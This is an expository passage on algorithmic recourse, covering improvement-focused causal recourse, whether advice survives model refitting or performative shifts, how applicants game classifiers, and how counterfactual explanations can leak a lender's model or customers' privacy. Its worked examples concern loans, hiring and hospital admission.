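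### From meaningful recourse to a probability of improvement

In 2021 they proposed *meaningful recourse*, the easiest action after which both the prediction and the target are favourable. This rules out automatic commits, since the applicant would still be unqualified. To check the target, the adviser needs the equation that determines it, and they assumed that the features determine its value exactly. Any two applicants with the same recorded features would then have to be equally qualified, which is rarely realistic.

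König and colleagues therefore also proposed *effective recourse*, which requires that the model accept the person but allows only actions on causes of the target. Since no other action can improve the target, this restriction never excludes a meaningful recommendation. The adviser no longer needs the equation for the target, but must still know which features cause it. However, acting on a cause may not change the target enough. If the model overrates short courses, an applicant might take one, get an interview and still be unqualified. König and colleagues rule this out only for a model that predicts perfectly and still does after people act on the causes.

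*Improvement-focused causal recourse*, which they introduced in 2022, drops both the requirement of acceptance and the assumption of perfect prediction. It solves the problem

minimise cost(a, x) over the actions a,

subject to P(target favourable after a, given x) ≥ γ.

Here x is the person's current features and γ (gamma) is a probability that someone chooses beforehand, such as 0.95. In the hiring example, the method finds the easiest action after which the applicant would be qualified with a probability of at least 95 percent. (This includes the chance that she was qualified all along and the company refused her by mistake.)

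König and colleagues' method of recourse does not require acceptance. They argue that the requirement would be redundant whenever improvement already led to acceptance, and that in other cases it would rule out an easier way to improve only because the model failed to recognise it. Suppose a two-year apprenticeship taught as much as a master's degree but the model gave it little weight. An adviser who required acceptance would recommend the degree, while König and colleagues would recommend the apprenticeship and have the company make sure that its model recognises the result.

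### What the adviser has to know

The method has two versions. The individual version works out what would happen to one person, and it requires a complete structural causal model that includes the target. The adviser doesn't know whether a refused applicant is really unqualified, so the calculation weights both possibilities by how likely each is given her features.

The subgroup version requires only that the causal graph is known and that there are no hidden common causes. As in causal recourse, it averages over people who match the individual on the features that the action cannot affect. In the hospital example, vaccination can affect both infection and symptoms, so if the hospital knows nothing else about its visitors, the subgroup is everybody. If it also knows their zip codes, the subgroup is people with the same zip code as the individual.

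The hospital's equations show how the two versions can differ. Take an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms. The subgroup version gives her a 91 percent chance of being free of Covid if she gets vaccinated, since that is the rate among all vaccinated people. The individual version also uses her symptoms. In these simplified equations, vaccination protects 91 percent of people and has the opposite effect on the other 9 percent, who are infected only if they are vaccinated. Her symptoms suggest that she is infected without the vaccine and therefore belongs to the larger group. The probability that she does is

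(0.91 × 0.95) / (0.91 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.05) = 0.995.

With γ set at 0.95, the individual version would recommend vaccination to her, but the subgroup version would not. The individual version's extra precision depends entirely on the equations, which here describe the effects of a vaccine poorly.

### From improvement to acceptance

An applicant who becomes qualified will still want to know whether she'll get the interview. König and colleagues derive a minimum probability of acceptance from the probability of improvement. This assumes that the model's scores are accurate after people act, so that, for example, 70 percent of those who score 0.7 are qualified.

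Suppose many people follow advice that makes each of them qualified with probability 0.95. Their average score must then also be 0.95. The company accepts scores above 0.5. Let η (eta) be the share of people it accepts. Their scores are at most 1, while the scores of the people it refuses are at most 0.5, so

0.95 ≤ η × 1 + (1 − η) × 0.5.

Solving for η gives

η ≥ (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9.

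At least 90 percent of them will therefore get an interview. For an improvement probability γ and a threshold *t*, the minimum share is (γ − *t*) / (1 − *t*). If the company raised its threshold to 0.8, the same advice would guarantee an interview for only 75 percent, because more of the people who had improved could score below the threshold.

For the subgroup version, an ordinary model trained on past applicants can supply accurate scores if the new profiles occur in the training data and there are no hidden common causes. Acting on causes of the target then doesn't change how the target relates to the features that the best model uses. Faking an effect does change this relationship, because a long list of commits no longer indicates skill once applicants fake it.

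The individual version needs a different model, because the adviser may know something about a person that her new application doesn't show. König and colleagues give an abstract example that can be adapted to hiring, with scores for training, skill and portfolio. Skill is equally likely to match training or be one point higher, and portfolio is equally likely to match skill or be one point higher, up to a maximum of 2. Someone with a training score of 0 and a portfolio score of 2 must have a skill score of 1. If she raises her training to 1, her skill rises to 2, but her portfolio is already at the maximum. Based on her new application alone, the probability that her skill is 2 is only two thirds. (König and colleagues give one half, but two of the three equally likely ways to get these scores involve a skill of 2.) If the company also has her old application, it can be certain that her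 skill is 2. König and colleagues therefore recommend that the model for returning applicants also use their earlier features and the action they took.

They would tell people the resulting probability and the group it applies to, for example that among people who share your zip code, vaccination leads to admission with at least a certain probability.

### Testing the advice on simulated people

König and colleagues compared their method with causal recourse and Wachter-style counterfactuals in four simulated settings, running each test 10 times with 200 people. The first two settings were abstract and had three features each. All three features caused the target in one setting, while one feature was an effect of it in the other. The third modeled programmers, with experience and education as causes of skill and GitHub statistics as effects. The fourth was a more detailed version of the Covid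 example, with seven or more features, including vaccinations and symptoms.

The table shows the results for the individual versions, with causal recourse required to give a 95 percent chance of acceptance and the researchers' own method a 95 percent chance of improvement. The refitted models were trained on the same data as the original and were about as accurate. Costs can be compared only within a setting.

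| Setting | Advice | Target favourable afterwards | Accepted by original model | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.4 |
| Three causes | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.1 |
| Two causes, one effect | Causal recourse | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.2 |
| Two causes, one effect | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.3 |
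| Programming skill | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
| Programming skill | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
| Covid | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.5 |
| Covid | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.0 |

In the programming setting, causal recourse and Wachter-style counterfactuals recommended only changes to people's GitHub profiles, such as more commits. Almost everyone who followed this advice was accepted but remained unqualified. Wachter-style counterfactuals also did about as badly as causal recourse in the other settings, with improvement rates of 41 percent in the setting with three causes, 17 percent in the setting with one effect, and zero in the Covid setting.

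Restricting advice to causes of the outcome is not enough to make improvement likely. Causal recourse produced improvement only about half the time even when all the features were causes and gaming was impossible. It recommends the easiest changes that would get a person accepted, which tends to leave them with a score near 0.5, where they have about an even chance of a good outcome.

In the programming setting, improvement-focused advice cost about a hundred times as much as causal recourse. The exact ratio means little, because the researchers had set the cost of one step up in education equal to that of 50,000 commits, but a degree is clearly much more work than running a tool. In the abstract setting with one effect, the two methods cost about the same when the researchers lowered the required probability to 75 percent (2.2 for improvement-focused advice and 2.3 for causal recourse).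 However, 77 percent of people had a favourable target after following the improvement-focused advice, compared with 25 percent for causal recourse.

Advice that led to improvement nearly always worked with the refitted models, while advice from the older methods often failed in three of the settings. In the Covid setting, however, advice from the older methods worked just as well with the refitted models, presumably because all the models relied on symptoms in much the same way. The refitted models were trained only on the original data, so the test does not show what happens when a company retrains on data from people who have followed its advice.

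Although all the tests gave the method the correct causal knowledge, the subgroup version sometimes fell short of the stated probability. In the Covid setting, the required probability was 75 percent, but only 61 percent ended up with a favourable target. König and colleagues explain that the subgroups can include people whom the model had already accepted, and that those who seek recourse may do worse than their group's average. An applicant who hears "75 percent" will probably assume it describes refused applicants like her, so the lender should check the figure for refused applicants before giving it to her.

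### Retraining until the model settles

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, published in July 2026, is about finding a model and advice that suit each other. In its setup, a lender scores people by a weighted sum of their features and recommends to each person the action that raises their score the most, after subtracting a penalty for the effort involved. The action affects other features through a causal graph and may also affect the target. The lender then retrains its model on the changed data, which changes its recommendations. The process reaches equilibrium when retraining produces the same model again.

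The researchers tested this on simulated loan applicants with seven features and on the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. Full retraining settled within a few rounds on the Taiwanese data. On the simulated data, it settled when people made small changes but not large ones. Adjusting the model a little at a time worked more steadily. Equilibrium models also predicted the target better than a model trained without regard to people's responses, and this advantage grew with the size of the responses. The researchers proved convergence only for responses hundreds of millions of times weaker than some of those they tested, a much stricter condition than the results suggest is needed.

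The paper concludes that taking causes into account reduces the incentive to game. Its experiments support this only indirectly, since they measure prediction error, convergence and how the recommended actions are spread over the features, but not how often people are accepted without improving. The recommendations aim to raise the predicted score, so they can still include gaming if the model rewards it. An appendix also requires "improvement", but this too refers to the predicted score. For the Taiwanese clients, the target was a score from a model that the researchers had fitted to past defaults, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have become more likely to repay.

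The set-up also leaves out much of what makes gaming harmful. Changing a feature is equally hard for everyone, and the best action doesn't depend on a person's current features, so everyone makes the same change. If all applicants added 100 commits, the skilled ones would still have more commits than the others. In practice, rejected applicants have the most reason to add commits, which makes it harder to tell skilled applicants from the others.

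### Should advice have to lead to improvement?

A company that promises an interview to anyone who makes more commits will have to interview people it knows to be unqualified. König and colleagues call such a promise "a binding commitment to misclassification". Under the hospital's equations, the error rate would rise from 5 to 50 percent if everyone with symptoms hid them with cough drops, because the hospital would then admit all its visitors, half of whom would be infected. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) judges recourse by whether it reduces a classifier's errors across the population, so by its standard this advice would be harmful.

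If the company makes no promise, the applicant takes the risk instead, because the company may retrain its model before she reapplies. König and colleagues argue that any accurate model would accept applicants who have really improved, but this holds only when there is room for everyone who qualifies. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, points out that competition for limited places can raise the score people need even if the model stays the same.

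The norm's main disadvantage is that applicants lose access to easier options. König and colleagues acknowledge that tuning a GitHub profile takes far less effort than getting a degree, and that this is an advantage for the applicant. They answer that she gets more for the extra effort, because she becomes suited to the job and depends less on one version of the model. That is a good answer for someone planning a career, but it is less persuasive for someone who needs an interview next month and could pass it, or who can't spend two years studying. An audit explanation would reveal the role of GitHub activity, but only if the applicant knew to ask for one. Requiring improvement also gives the company another reason to leave features out of its advice, which adds to the unchecked power that *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* warns of.

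The norm also makes sense only if the target is worth improving. König and colleagues admit that in hiring the target can be unclear. A company may use its managers' ratings of past employees as a measure of skill. If the managers underrated people who left on time to look after their children, working late would count as improvement. König and colleagues reply that vague targets, disparities in data and mistaken causal models are problems for every method of recourse. This seems only partly right. Causal recourse is also affected by a model's faults, but a company using it can tell someone how to be accepted without claiming that she will have improved, which it may not be entitled to claim.

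König and colleagues concede that gaming is not always wrong. Miller and colleagues note that people usually judge gaming from the point of view of whoever runs the system, and cite work arguing that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a system treats them.

Gaming can even correct a wrong decision. About 5 percent of the visitors with symptoms in the hospital example are not infected. If one of them takes cough drops for a harmless cough and is let in, her infection status hasn't changed, but the hospital's decision is now right. A skilled programmer whose work belongs to her employer may have nothing on GitHub. If she published a few projects, she would gain acceptance without improvement, which fits the definition of gaming, but the company would be interviewing a qualified person. Telling her to get a master's degree would be poor advice. The argument about misclassification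 is a reason for the company not to promise everyone interviews for commits, but not a reason to keep her from showing that she is already qualified.

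## Whether the advice still holds on reapplication

Suppose the applicant who scored $200,000 spends two years saving the $5,000 that the lender recommended. By the time she applies again, the lender may have replaced the model that refused her. The explanation of that refusal is still true, because it concerns a past decision, and anyone with a copy of the old model can check it. But the recommendation concerns her next application, which a new model may decide. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, call such a recommendation an implicit contract, under which someone who follows it will get a favourable decision.

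The advice may no longer hold when the applicant reapplies, for three reasons. The lender may have refitted its model and got one that is just as accurate but decides her case differently. The population may have changed, so that the old rule no longer predicts who repays. Or people who followed the advice may have changed the data the lender learns from.

### A refit that is just as accurate

Suppose the refitted rule gives the bank balance a weight of four instead of five, and approves anyone who scores at least $198,000. For people whose balance is exactly 30 percent of their salary, nothing changes, since both rules approve them from a salary of $90,000. But the applicant, who now has $30,000 in the bank, scores

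75,000 + 4 × 30,000 = $195,000,

and the lender refuses her again. Had she got the $10,000 raise instead, she would have scored $197,000 and also failed. Another $750 in savings would have satisfied both rules.

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci found in 2020, according to König and colleagues, that refitting a model can invalidate advice even if the data stay the same. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju argued in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) that the advice that requires the least of people is also the most likely to fail, because it leaves them close to the boundary between refusal and acceptance. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which it describes as the first method designed to give advice that remains valid when the model changes.

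Many such methods now exist, but their developers tested them against different model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compared six of them and two ordinary methods on the same model changes. They made 200 altered versions of each of several neural networks, for example by resampling the training data, restarting training from new random weights, changing the network's size, or slightly altering the weights. The table shows their results for home equity credit lines. The size of a recommended change is the average over all features, in median absolute deviations.

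| Method | How it allows for a new model | Advice that still worked | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter-style | It doesn't | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbour | It doesn't; it copies an approved person | 83% | 0.86 |
| RBR | Considers shifts in the data near the boundary | 67% | 0.49 |
| ROAR | Considers small changes to a straight-line approximation of the model | 93% | 0.48 |
| APΔS | Tries random small changes to the weights | 95% | 0.36 |
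| BetaRCE | Tries the advice on 32 retrained models | 98% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | Covers every small change to the weights | 99% | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced | Requires high, steady scores for similar inputs | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | The same, with a higher standard | 100% | 1.37 |

Almost half of the Wachter-style advice failed under the new models, although those models mostly agreed with the old ones. Across the study's four datasets, even resampling the training data changed only about 5 percent of predictions. But Wachter-style advice moves people close to the decision boundary, where such changes happen.

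RobX made the advice reliable but required changes about 2.2 times as large. Its strict version required still larger changes, with no added benefit here. APΔS advice required smaller changes than Wachter-style advice and worked far more often, but on breast cancer data only 58 percent of it survived. On that data, 94 percent survived when the researchers slightly changed the model's weights, but only 11 percent when they retrained from new random weights. The APΔS guarantee covers only small changes to the weights, so it is of little use to a lender that retrains from scratch. ROAR's figure excludes the 7 percent of its advice that failed even with the original model.

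Kostrzewa and Zięba let every feature change and ignored how one feature affects another, so 2.2 times the distance may not take 2.2 times the effort. They also drew all their data from the same population.

### A change in the population

The most direct evidence on changes in the population is still the experiment by Rawal and colleagues. They trained a model on one dataset, worked out advice for the people it refused, trained the same type of model on a second dataset, and checked whether it would accept those who had followed the advice. The pairs were bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, school pupils in Jordan and Kuwait, and German credit records before and after correction. The table shows how much of the Wachter-style advice failed.

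| Model | Bail, two years later | Pupils, another country | Credit, corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 1% | 76% | 37% |
| XGBoost | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | no advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

The lender would find it hard to predict these failure rates from the information available beforehand. On the bail data, logistic regression was 94 percent accurate on the first dataset and 95 percent on the second, but nearly all the advice based on it failed. Causal recourse was no more reliable. On the credit data, where the researchers had a causal model, it failed 0 percent of the time with logistic regression and 96 percent with a random forest.

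The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a new population from that of ordinary retraining, because the researchers did not also retrain on fresh data from the old population. The school datasets had fewer than 130 pupils each, so those figures are rough. Still, the results make it doubtful that a lender can promise its advice will hold after a recession.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes newer methods that offer a set of actions with a guaranteed probability of remaining valid across plausible future populations. Somebody still has to decide which populations are plausible, and the guarantee doesn't cover any others.

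### When the advice changes the data

A lender can't do much about a recession, but it controls its own advice. If hundreds of refused programmers respond to a company's advice by generating commits on GitHub, commits will carry less weight in the company's next model, and the company will refuse the people who followed the advice.

In their 2025 paper, König and colleagues call advice *performatively valid* if the refitted model accepts everyone whom the original model would have accepted after they followed the advice. This must hold no matter how many people in the new data followed it. The definition assumes that the refitted model is the best possible one for the new data and that the threshold stays the same.

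Advice meets this standard if, among people with the same features, knowing who followed the advice would not help predict the target. Advice to generate commits fails because, of two applicants with 300 commits each, the one who made them on a company's advice is probably less skilled.

König and colleagues prove that, without hidden common causes, the advice can fail for only two reasons. The first is that it tells people to change effects of the target, as with the commits. The second is that effects of the target influence the advice, because the model or the method that generates the advice uses them as inputs. A company that refuses people for low GitHub activity and then advises them to get a degree avoids the first problem but not the second.

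Their example of advice to change an effect is a closed psychiatric facility. A patient applies to spend a day outside, and a model predicts whether this would be safe. It uses the patient's general risk score and a quick examination of their mood that day. If high values mean low risk, the equations are

safety := general score + U₁

examination := safety + U₂.

U₁ might represent the weather and U₂ the choice of questions. The general score, U₁ and U₂ each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A day out is safe if its safety score is at least 0. The best model approves a day out if the patient's general score and examination score add up to at least 0, the point where the chance of a safe day reaches 50 percent.

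A patient with a general score of −1 therefore needs 1 in the examination. Suppose the facility tells refused patients which answers would have got them there. A patient who gives those answers has not become any safer, and the examination now reveals nothing about them. Only the general score does, and with a score of −1 the chance of a safe day is about 16 percent. If half of the patients with this profile have followed the advice, the chance for the profile as a whole is

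0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 16% = 33%.

The refitted model will refuse them all, including patients who honestly scored 1. As more patients follow the advice, the boundary moves towards a general score of 0, whatever the examination result. Patients with an unfavourable general score are refused again, even though they did what the facility told them to do. Those with a favourable one are still released, because the general score remains informative.

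### Advice on causes can fail too

Advice can fail on reapplication even if it tells people to change only causes of the target, as an example from König and colleagues shows. Half of the applicants for a programming job have a degree. Applicants also vary in autonomy, which the company can't observe and which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55, so the degree helps a little. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without a degree are active only if they are qualified.

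The company accepts everyone with a degree, since 55 percent of them are qualified, and everyone else who is active on GitHub. It refuses people with neither and advises them to get a degree. But these are precisely the people whose autonomy is below 0.55. After they graduate, only those between 0.45 and 0.55 are qualified, which is 18 percent of them. Once they make up a fifth of all graduates in the data, the share of graduates who are qualified falls to

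0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 55% = 48%,

and the refitted model refuses every graduate, including those who never needed advice.

The counterexample is less damaging to improvement-focused recourse, which also requires a high probability of improvement. With the required probability set at 95 percent, the method would not have recommended a degree that leaves only 18 percent of people qualified. It would have recommended nothing, which would not have helped the applicants but would have spared them the tuition fees.

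König and colleagues also prove that advice on causes is safe under either of two assumptions:

- The unobserved influences on the target and its effects are drawn afresh before the person reapplies, like the weather at the facility. Whatever the old features revealed about them is then out of date.
- These influences stay the same, but the features reveal as much about them after the action as before. This holds if, for example, all the relationships are linear and the unobserved influences simply add to them. It fails in the degree example because GitHub activity reveals autonomy only in people without a degree.

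A company would find it hard to check either assumption, because both concern things it doesn't observe.

### How far acceptance fell

König and colleagues then simulated the whole cycle in six settings, each with one cause and one effect of the target. Five settings were artificial. For the sixth, college admission, they fitted a linear causal model to real student data and predicted first-year grades. Refused applicants followed the advice. Unlike in the earlier test of improvement-focused recourse, the researchers then refitted the model, using data in which these applicants made up a third. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of these applicants whom the model accepted.

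| Setting | Wachter-style | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise added | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, noise multiplied | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise added | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise multiplied | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College admission | −81 | −81 | 0 |

The version of causal recourse that averages over similar people did about as badly, falling 79 points in college admission. Improvement-focused advice held up even in the three settings that satisfy neither assumption. In the cubic setting, this advice changed how the features relate to the target, but in the applicants' favour.

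The researchers made effects easier to change than causes, so that Wachter-style and causal recourse would always recommend changing the effect. The falls therefore show what happens when those methods recommend gaming, but not how often they do. The improvement-focused method also used correct causal information. For the loan applicant, whether the advice holds depends largely on why savings predict repayment. If savings help people keep up payments through a bad month, the $5,000 deposit should still predict repayment. If savings only indicate careful habits, the lender will learn to ignore them once many applicants add money they received as gifts.

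Advice that many people follow can also fail even if the model is not refitted, when the number of places is fixed. Jabbari simulated lenders and other institutions that always accept the same share of people, usually 40 percent. When everyone who could reach the old threshold did so, hardly more of the refused applicants got in than if nobody had acted, because the threshold rose too. Advice that anticipated the rise worked better but required more effort. On Californian income data, allowing people to make larger changes raised the share of refused applicants who got in from 10 to 51 percent, while the average measured effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11.

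### More mistakes at the boundary

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* shows that recourse can make a model less accurate even if nobody games the model. This happens because the smallest sufficient change leaves people at the decision boundary, where they have only about an even chance of a good outcome.

The paper works this out for two equally large groups, say people who will repay and people who won't, whose features follow bell curves. The best model misclassifies 12 percent of people. If everyone it refuses moves to the boundary, and their chance of repaying rises to match their new features, half of them will default. They are half of the population, so their defaults account for 25 points of the new error rate. Errors among people accepted from the start account for another 6, for a total of 31 percent. If following the advice doesn't change their chance of repaying,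 the total is 50 percent.

On census income data, the error rate of logistic regression rose from 21 to 30 percent with Wachter-style advice, and the error rates of five neural networks rose from 16 percent to between 27 and 38 percent. There were exceptions, such as boosted trees, whose error rate fell from 15 to 5 percent. The researchers used a separate model to estimate how real people would have turned out after following the advice, because this can't be observed.

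The paper counts a rise in errors as harm, which seems too quick. In the bell-curve example, about 12 percent of the refused applicants would have repaid a loan. After recourse, all the refused applicants get loans, and half repay while half default. Whether that is worse depends on how bad a default is for the borrower and the bank. The result is a strong argument against advice that only gets people to the decision boundary, but a much weaker one against advice that leaves them with a 95 percent chance of repaying.

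A lender that expects these errors also has a reason to raise its threshold. Suppose refused applicants are willing to save up to $5,000 each. If the lender raises the threshold from $225,000 to $250,000, the only people who can reach it are those who would have been approved anyway, and some of them now have to save first. If the extra savings make them more likely to repay, the lender gets safer customers. Otherwise, everyone gets the same decision as before, but some people have to work much harder for it. Fokkema (2023) points out in *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* that the lender would keep its accuracy while loans became harder to get.

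### Who pays for keeping the promise

The methods in the credit-line comparison recommend that the applicant make a larger change than the current model requires. Ganesh and colleagues argue that this is unfair as well as burdensome. Advice that satisfies many possible models steers people toward profiles for which favourable outcomes clearly outnumber unfavourable ones in the data, and those profiles tend to be typical of the majority. A self-taught programmer might be told she needs a degree because every model rewards one. In tests on 36 datasets, more reliable advice was mostly associated with larger gaps between groups in the burden of refusals and the effort needed to reverse them.

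They propose that the lender share the cost. When it refits, it can train several equally accurate models and deploy the one that honours the most past advice. If each model would accept a particular applicant with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* models does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If advice has a 52 percent chance of surviving a refit, letting the lender choose among three candidate models raises that chance to 89 percent. The formula is for one applicant, though, and the lender has to use the same model for everybody, even if two applicants need different ones. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models still helped, mostly where a moderate share of the advice would otherwise have survived. This adds little work for the lender, since developers usually train several models anyway. But it probably can't help with advice that has undermined itself, because any accurate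 model trained on generated commits will give them little weight.

A lender could also guarantee its advice for a fixed period, as Wachter and colleagues suggested. The lender bears the cost of loans it would have refused under its new model, and may pass some of that cost on to other borrowers through higher interest rates. If places are limited, new applicants lose places to people with guarantees. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon and Radanović (2025) designed advice to stay valid for a set period while other applicants also act on advice. A lender that used such advice should have to make fewer loans solely because of its guarantee.

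An expiry date without a guarantee is cheaper for the lender, but it only warns the applicant that the advice may stop holding. It also favours people who can act quickly. Someone who saves $200 a month needs 25 months to save $5,000, so advice that expires after a year is useless to her, while an applicant whose family can give him the money can use it next week. She is still better off knowing the expiry date before she starts saving.

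The lender might instead state the probability that the advice will work and leave the risk with the applicant. She can then decide whether to try, provided she understands what the number measures. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user set a minimum for the average score that a collection of plausible models gives the new profile. An average score of 0.6 isn't a 60 percent chance of acceptance. If two models return 0.9 and three return 0.4, the average is 0.6, but only two of the five would accept her at a threshold of 0.5. Such figures also don't account for a recession or for a thousand other people receiving the same advice.

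A two-year guarantee seems the fairest of these options for an applicant who needs two years to save. The lender chose the advice and decides when to refit the model, so it is better placed than she is to bear the risk. It can afford that risk more easily if following the advice also makes her more likely to repay.

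## How much an explanation should say

A lender that honors its advice for two years still has to decide how much to tell the applicant. An auditor needs an explanation that is as *complete* as possible, while advice can be *selective*, leaving out true reasons or options that don't serve the recipient's purpose. Leaving out region A because the bonus would embarrass the lender doesn't count as selectivity, even though the applicant gets the same letter either way.

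### Reasons to say little

Another main finding of Miller's survey is that people rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a number that can be infinite, and biases influence which ones they pick. He also stresses that explaining is social, part of a conversation in which the explainer adapts the explanation to what they think the listener believes.

A refused applicant may well be content with one sentence about her savings. But if the explanation comes in a letter, she can't ask for more, as she could in a conversation.

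Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactual explanations to give only the minimum information needed to change a decision. They point out that people can hold about seven items in working memory, while a modern neural network can have more than ten million parameters. They also wanted explanations that companies could accept, since companies have reasons not to publish their models, such as protecting other people's privacy.

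Neither reason applies to auditors, because they can use software to track more than seven items and a lender can show them its model in confidence.

A complete explanation can also be short. In the original loan example, the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance comes to at least $225,000. The applicant could easily understand this rule and use it to check any combination of salary and savings. The main reason not to tell her is that the lender wants to keep the rule secret.

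### Two options that give away the rule

If the lender tells the applicant only that it would have approved her with $30,000 in the bank, she can't tell whether a raise would have worked instead. Suppose the lender adds a second option, a salary of $100,000 with her present $25,000 in the bank. If she knows that the score is a weighted sum of these two features, and that each option is the smallest change to that feature that would have got her approved, she can work out the entire rule.

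Both profiles must score exactly the threshold, *t*. If w₁ is the weight of salary and w₂ the weight of the bank balance, then

100,000w₁ + 25,000w₂ = t

75,000w₁ + 30,000w₂ = t.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 25,000w₁ = 5,000w₂, so a dollar in the bank counts five times as much as a dollar of salary. If a dollar of salary counts as 1, the threshold is 100,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $225,000. Someone who didn't know the rule was linear would learn much less from the same two options. So how complete an explanation is depends partly on what the recipient already knows.

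*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows how many counterfactuals are needed to reveal a linear rule. With *p* features, *p* profiles on the boundary are enough if they are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Under Euclidean distance, one counterfactual reveals the whole rule, as it did in the audit of the lender. Under L1 distance, which gives sparse answers that reveal less, someone who can choose which profiles to ask about normally needs *p* + 1.

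A lender can therefore reveal its rule by accident. To help people find errors in their records, it might list, for each feature, the value that would have changed the decision on its own. But the change each feature needs is the gap in the score divided by that feature's weight, so the list reveals the weights. Yes-or-no features reveal less. If an address in region A would have been enough, the applicant learns that the bonus for that address is worth at least $25,000, but not whether it is worth more.

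Applicants who each receive only one counterfactual can still work out the rule by comparing letters. A man with a salary of $50,000 and $20,000 in the bank would learn that he needed a balance of $35,000. His new profile ($50,000 and $35,000) and the first applicant's ($75,000 and $30,000) again determine the rule.

A safety margin doesn't hide much either. If the lender told everyone to aim for a score of $230,000, the first applicant would need $30,000 more salary or $6,000 more in the bank. She would overestimate the threshold, but would still find that a dollar in the bank counts five times as much as a dollar of salary. Otto and colleagues find that, for distances like L1, a margin of known size doubles the number of queries needed, which would only slow down a determined attacker.

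More complicated models are also at risk of being copied. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) studies how to use closest counterfactuals to reconstruct decision trees and random forests, so that the copy gives the same output as the original for every input. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one of them, the attackers copied models trained on census data about income. After 1,000 queries, their copy agreed with the original about 93 percent of the time, although they had known only how each feature was distributed. The copies were better when the attackers got several diverse counterfactuals for each query, because diverse sets give attackers, like applicants, more information about the model.

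### Secrets of the lender and of its customers

A competitor could use a copy of the lender's model without paying to develop one, and applicants could use a copy to look for ways to game the model. A copy might also help an honest applicant, who could use it to test plans before spending two years on one. Her interests therefore conflict with the lender's, and it isn't obvious that the lender's should take priority.

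The privacy of the people in the training data is a better reason for caution. An attacker may be able to tell whether a person's record was in the training data from its distance to its counterfactual, because models often behave a little differently on records they were trained on. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which an attack on the home equity credit data correctly identified about 5 percent of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1 percent of outsiders. In several tests on other data, the attack did hardly better than guessing. The risk to particular people can be higher than the average, though, since unusual records tend to leak more.

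This attack needs only one counterfactual per person, so diverse sets aren't the only source of risk. Some methods reveal personal information more directly by presenting a real person from the data as the counterfactual. A lender using such a method might send one customer's salary and savings to another. The lender can avoid this by constructing a profile instead. It could also publish a simple rule, such as the one for salary and savings, whose two weights and threshold probably reveal little about any one customer.

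Another protection is differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, counterfactuals with such noise were hardly more useful for copying a model than no counterfactuals. But because the noise hides the boundary from everyone, it also keeps an applicant from learning exactly how much to save.

### Who decides what to leave out

If an explanation has to be partial, someone must choose what to include. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that this choice gives the lender a new kind of power over the applicant. Neither the law nor the technical proposals settle which features an explanation may include, how hard each one is to change, or how changing one affects another, so the lender decides, and can do so in whatever way suits it.

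One example is the interest rate that an explanation assumes. The lender might ask the applicant which rate she wants. It might instead choose the rate it thinks is right for her, which would be paternalistic, or the rate that earns the lender the most money, which would be self-dealing.

Suppose the lender charges 9 percent to people who score at least $225,000 and 6 percent to people who score at least $250,000. At her current salary, the applicant needs $30,000 in the bank for the first rate and $35,000 for the second. On a loan of $200,000, the lower rate would save her about $6,000 in interest in the first year, more than the extra $5,000 she would have to put aside. A letter that mentioned only the $30,000 would be true, and following it would get her a loan, but she might never learn that putting aside another $5,000 would get her the lower rate.

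Without an explanation, a loan applicant would know even less, but she might ask around or try another lender. A precise instruction gives her a reason to stop looking. Barocas and colleagues make a good case that partial explanations can steer people, but it doesn't follow that people would be better off with none.

### Ways to limit the lender's power

A common proposal is to offer a diverse set of counterfactuals and let the applicant choose. This helps when the lender doesn't know what would suit her, but less when the lender wants to steer her, because the lender also picks the set. It could suggest a raise, a deposit or a mixture of the two, all leading to the 9 percent loan.

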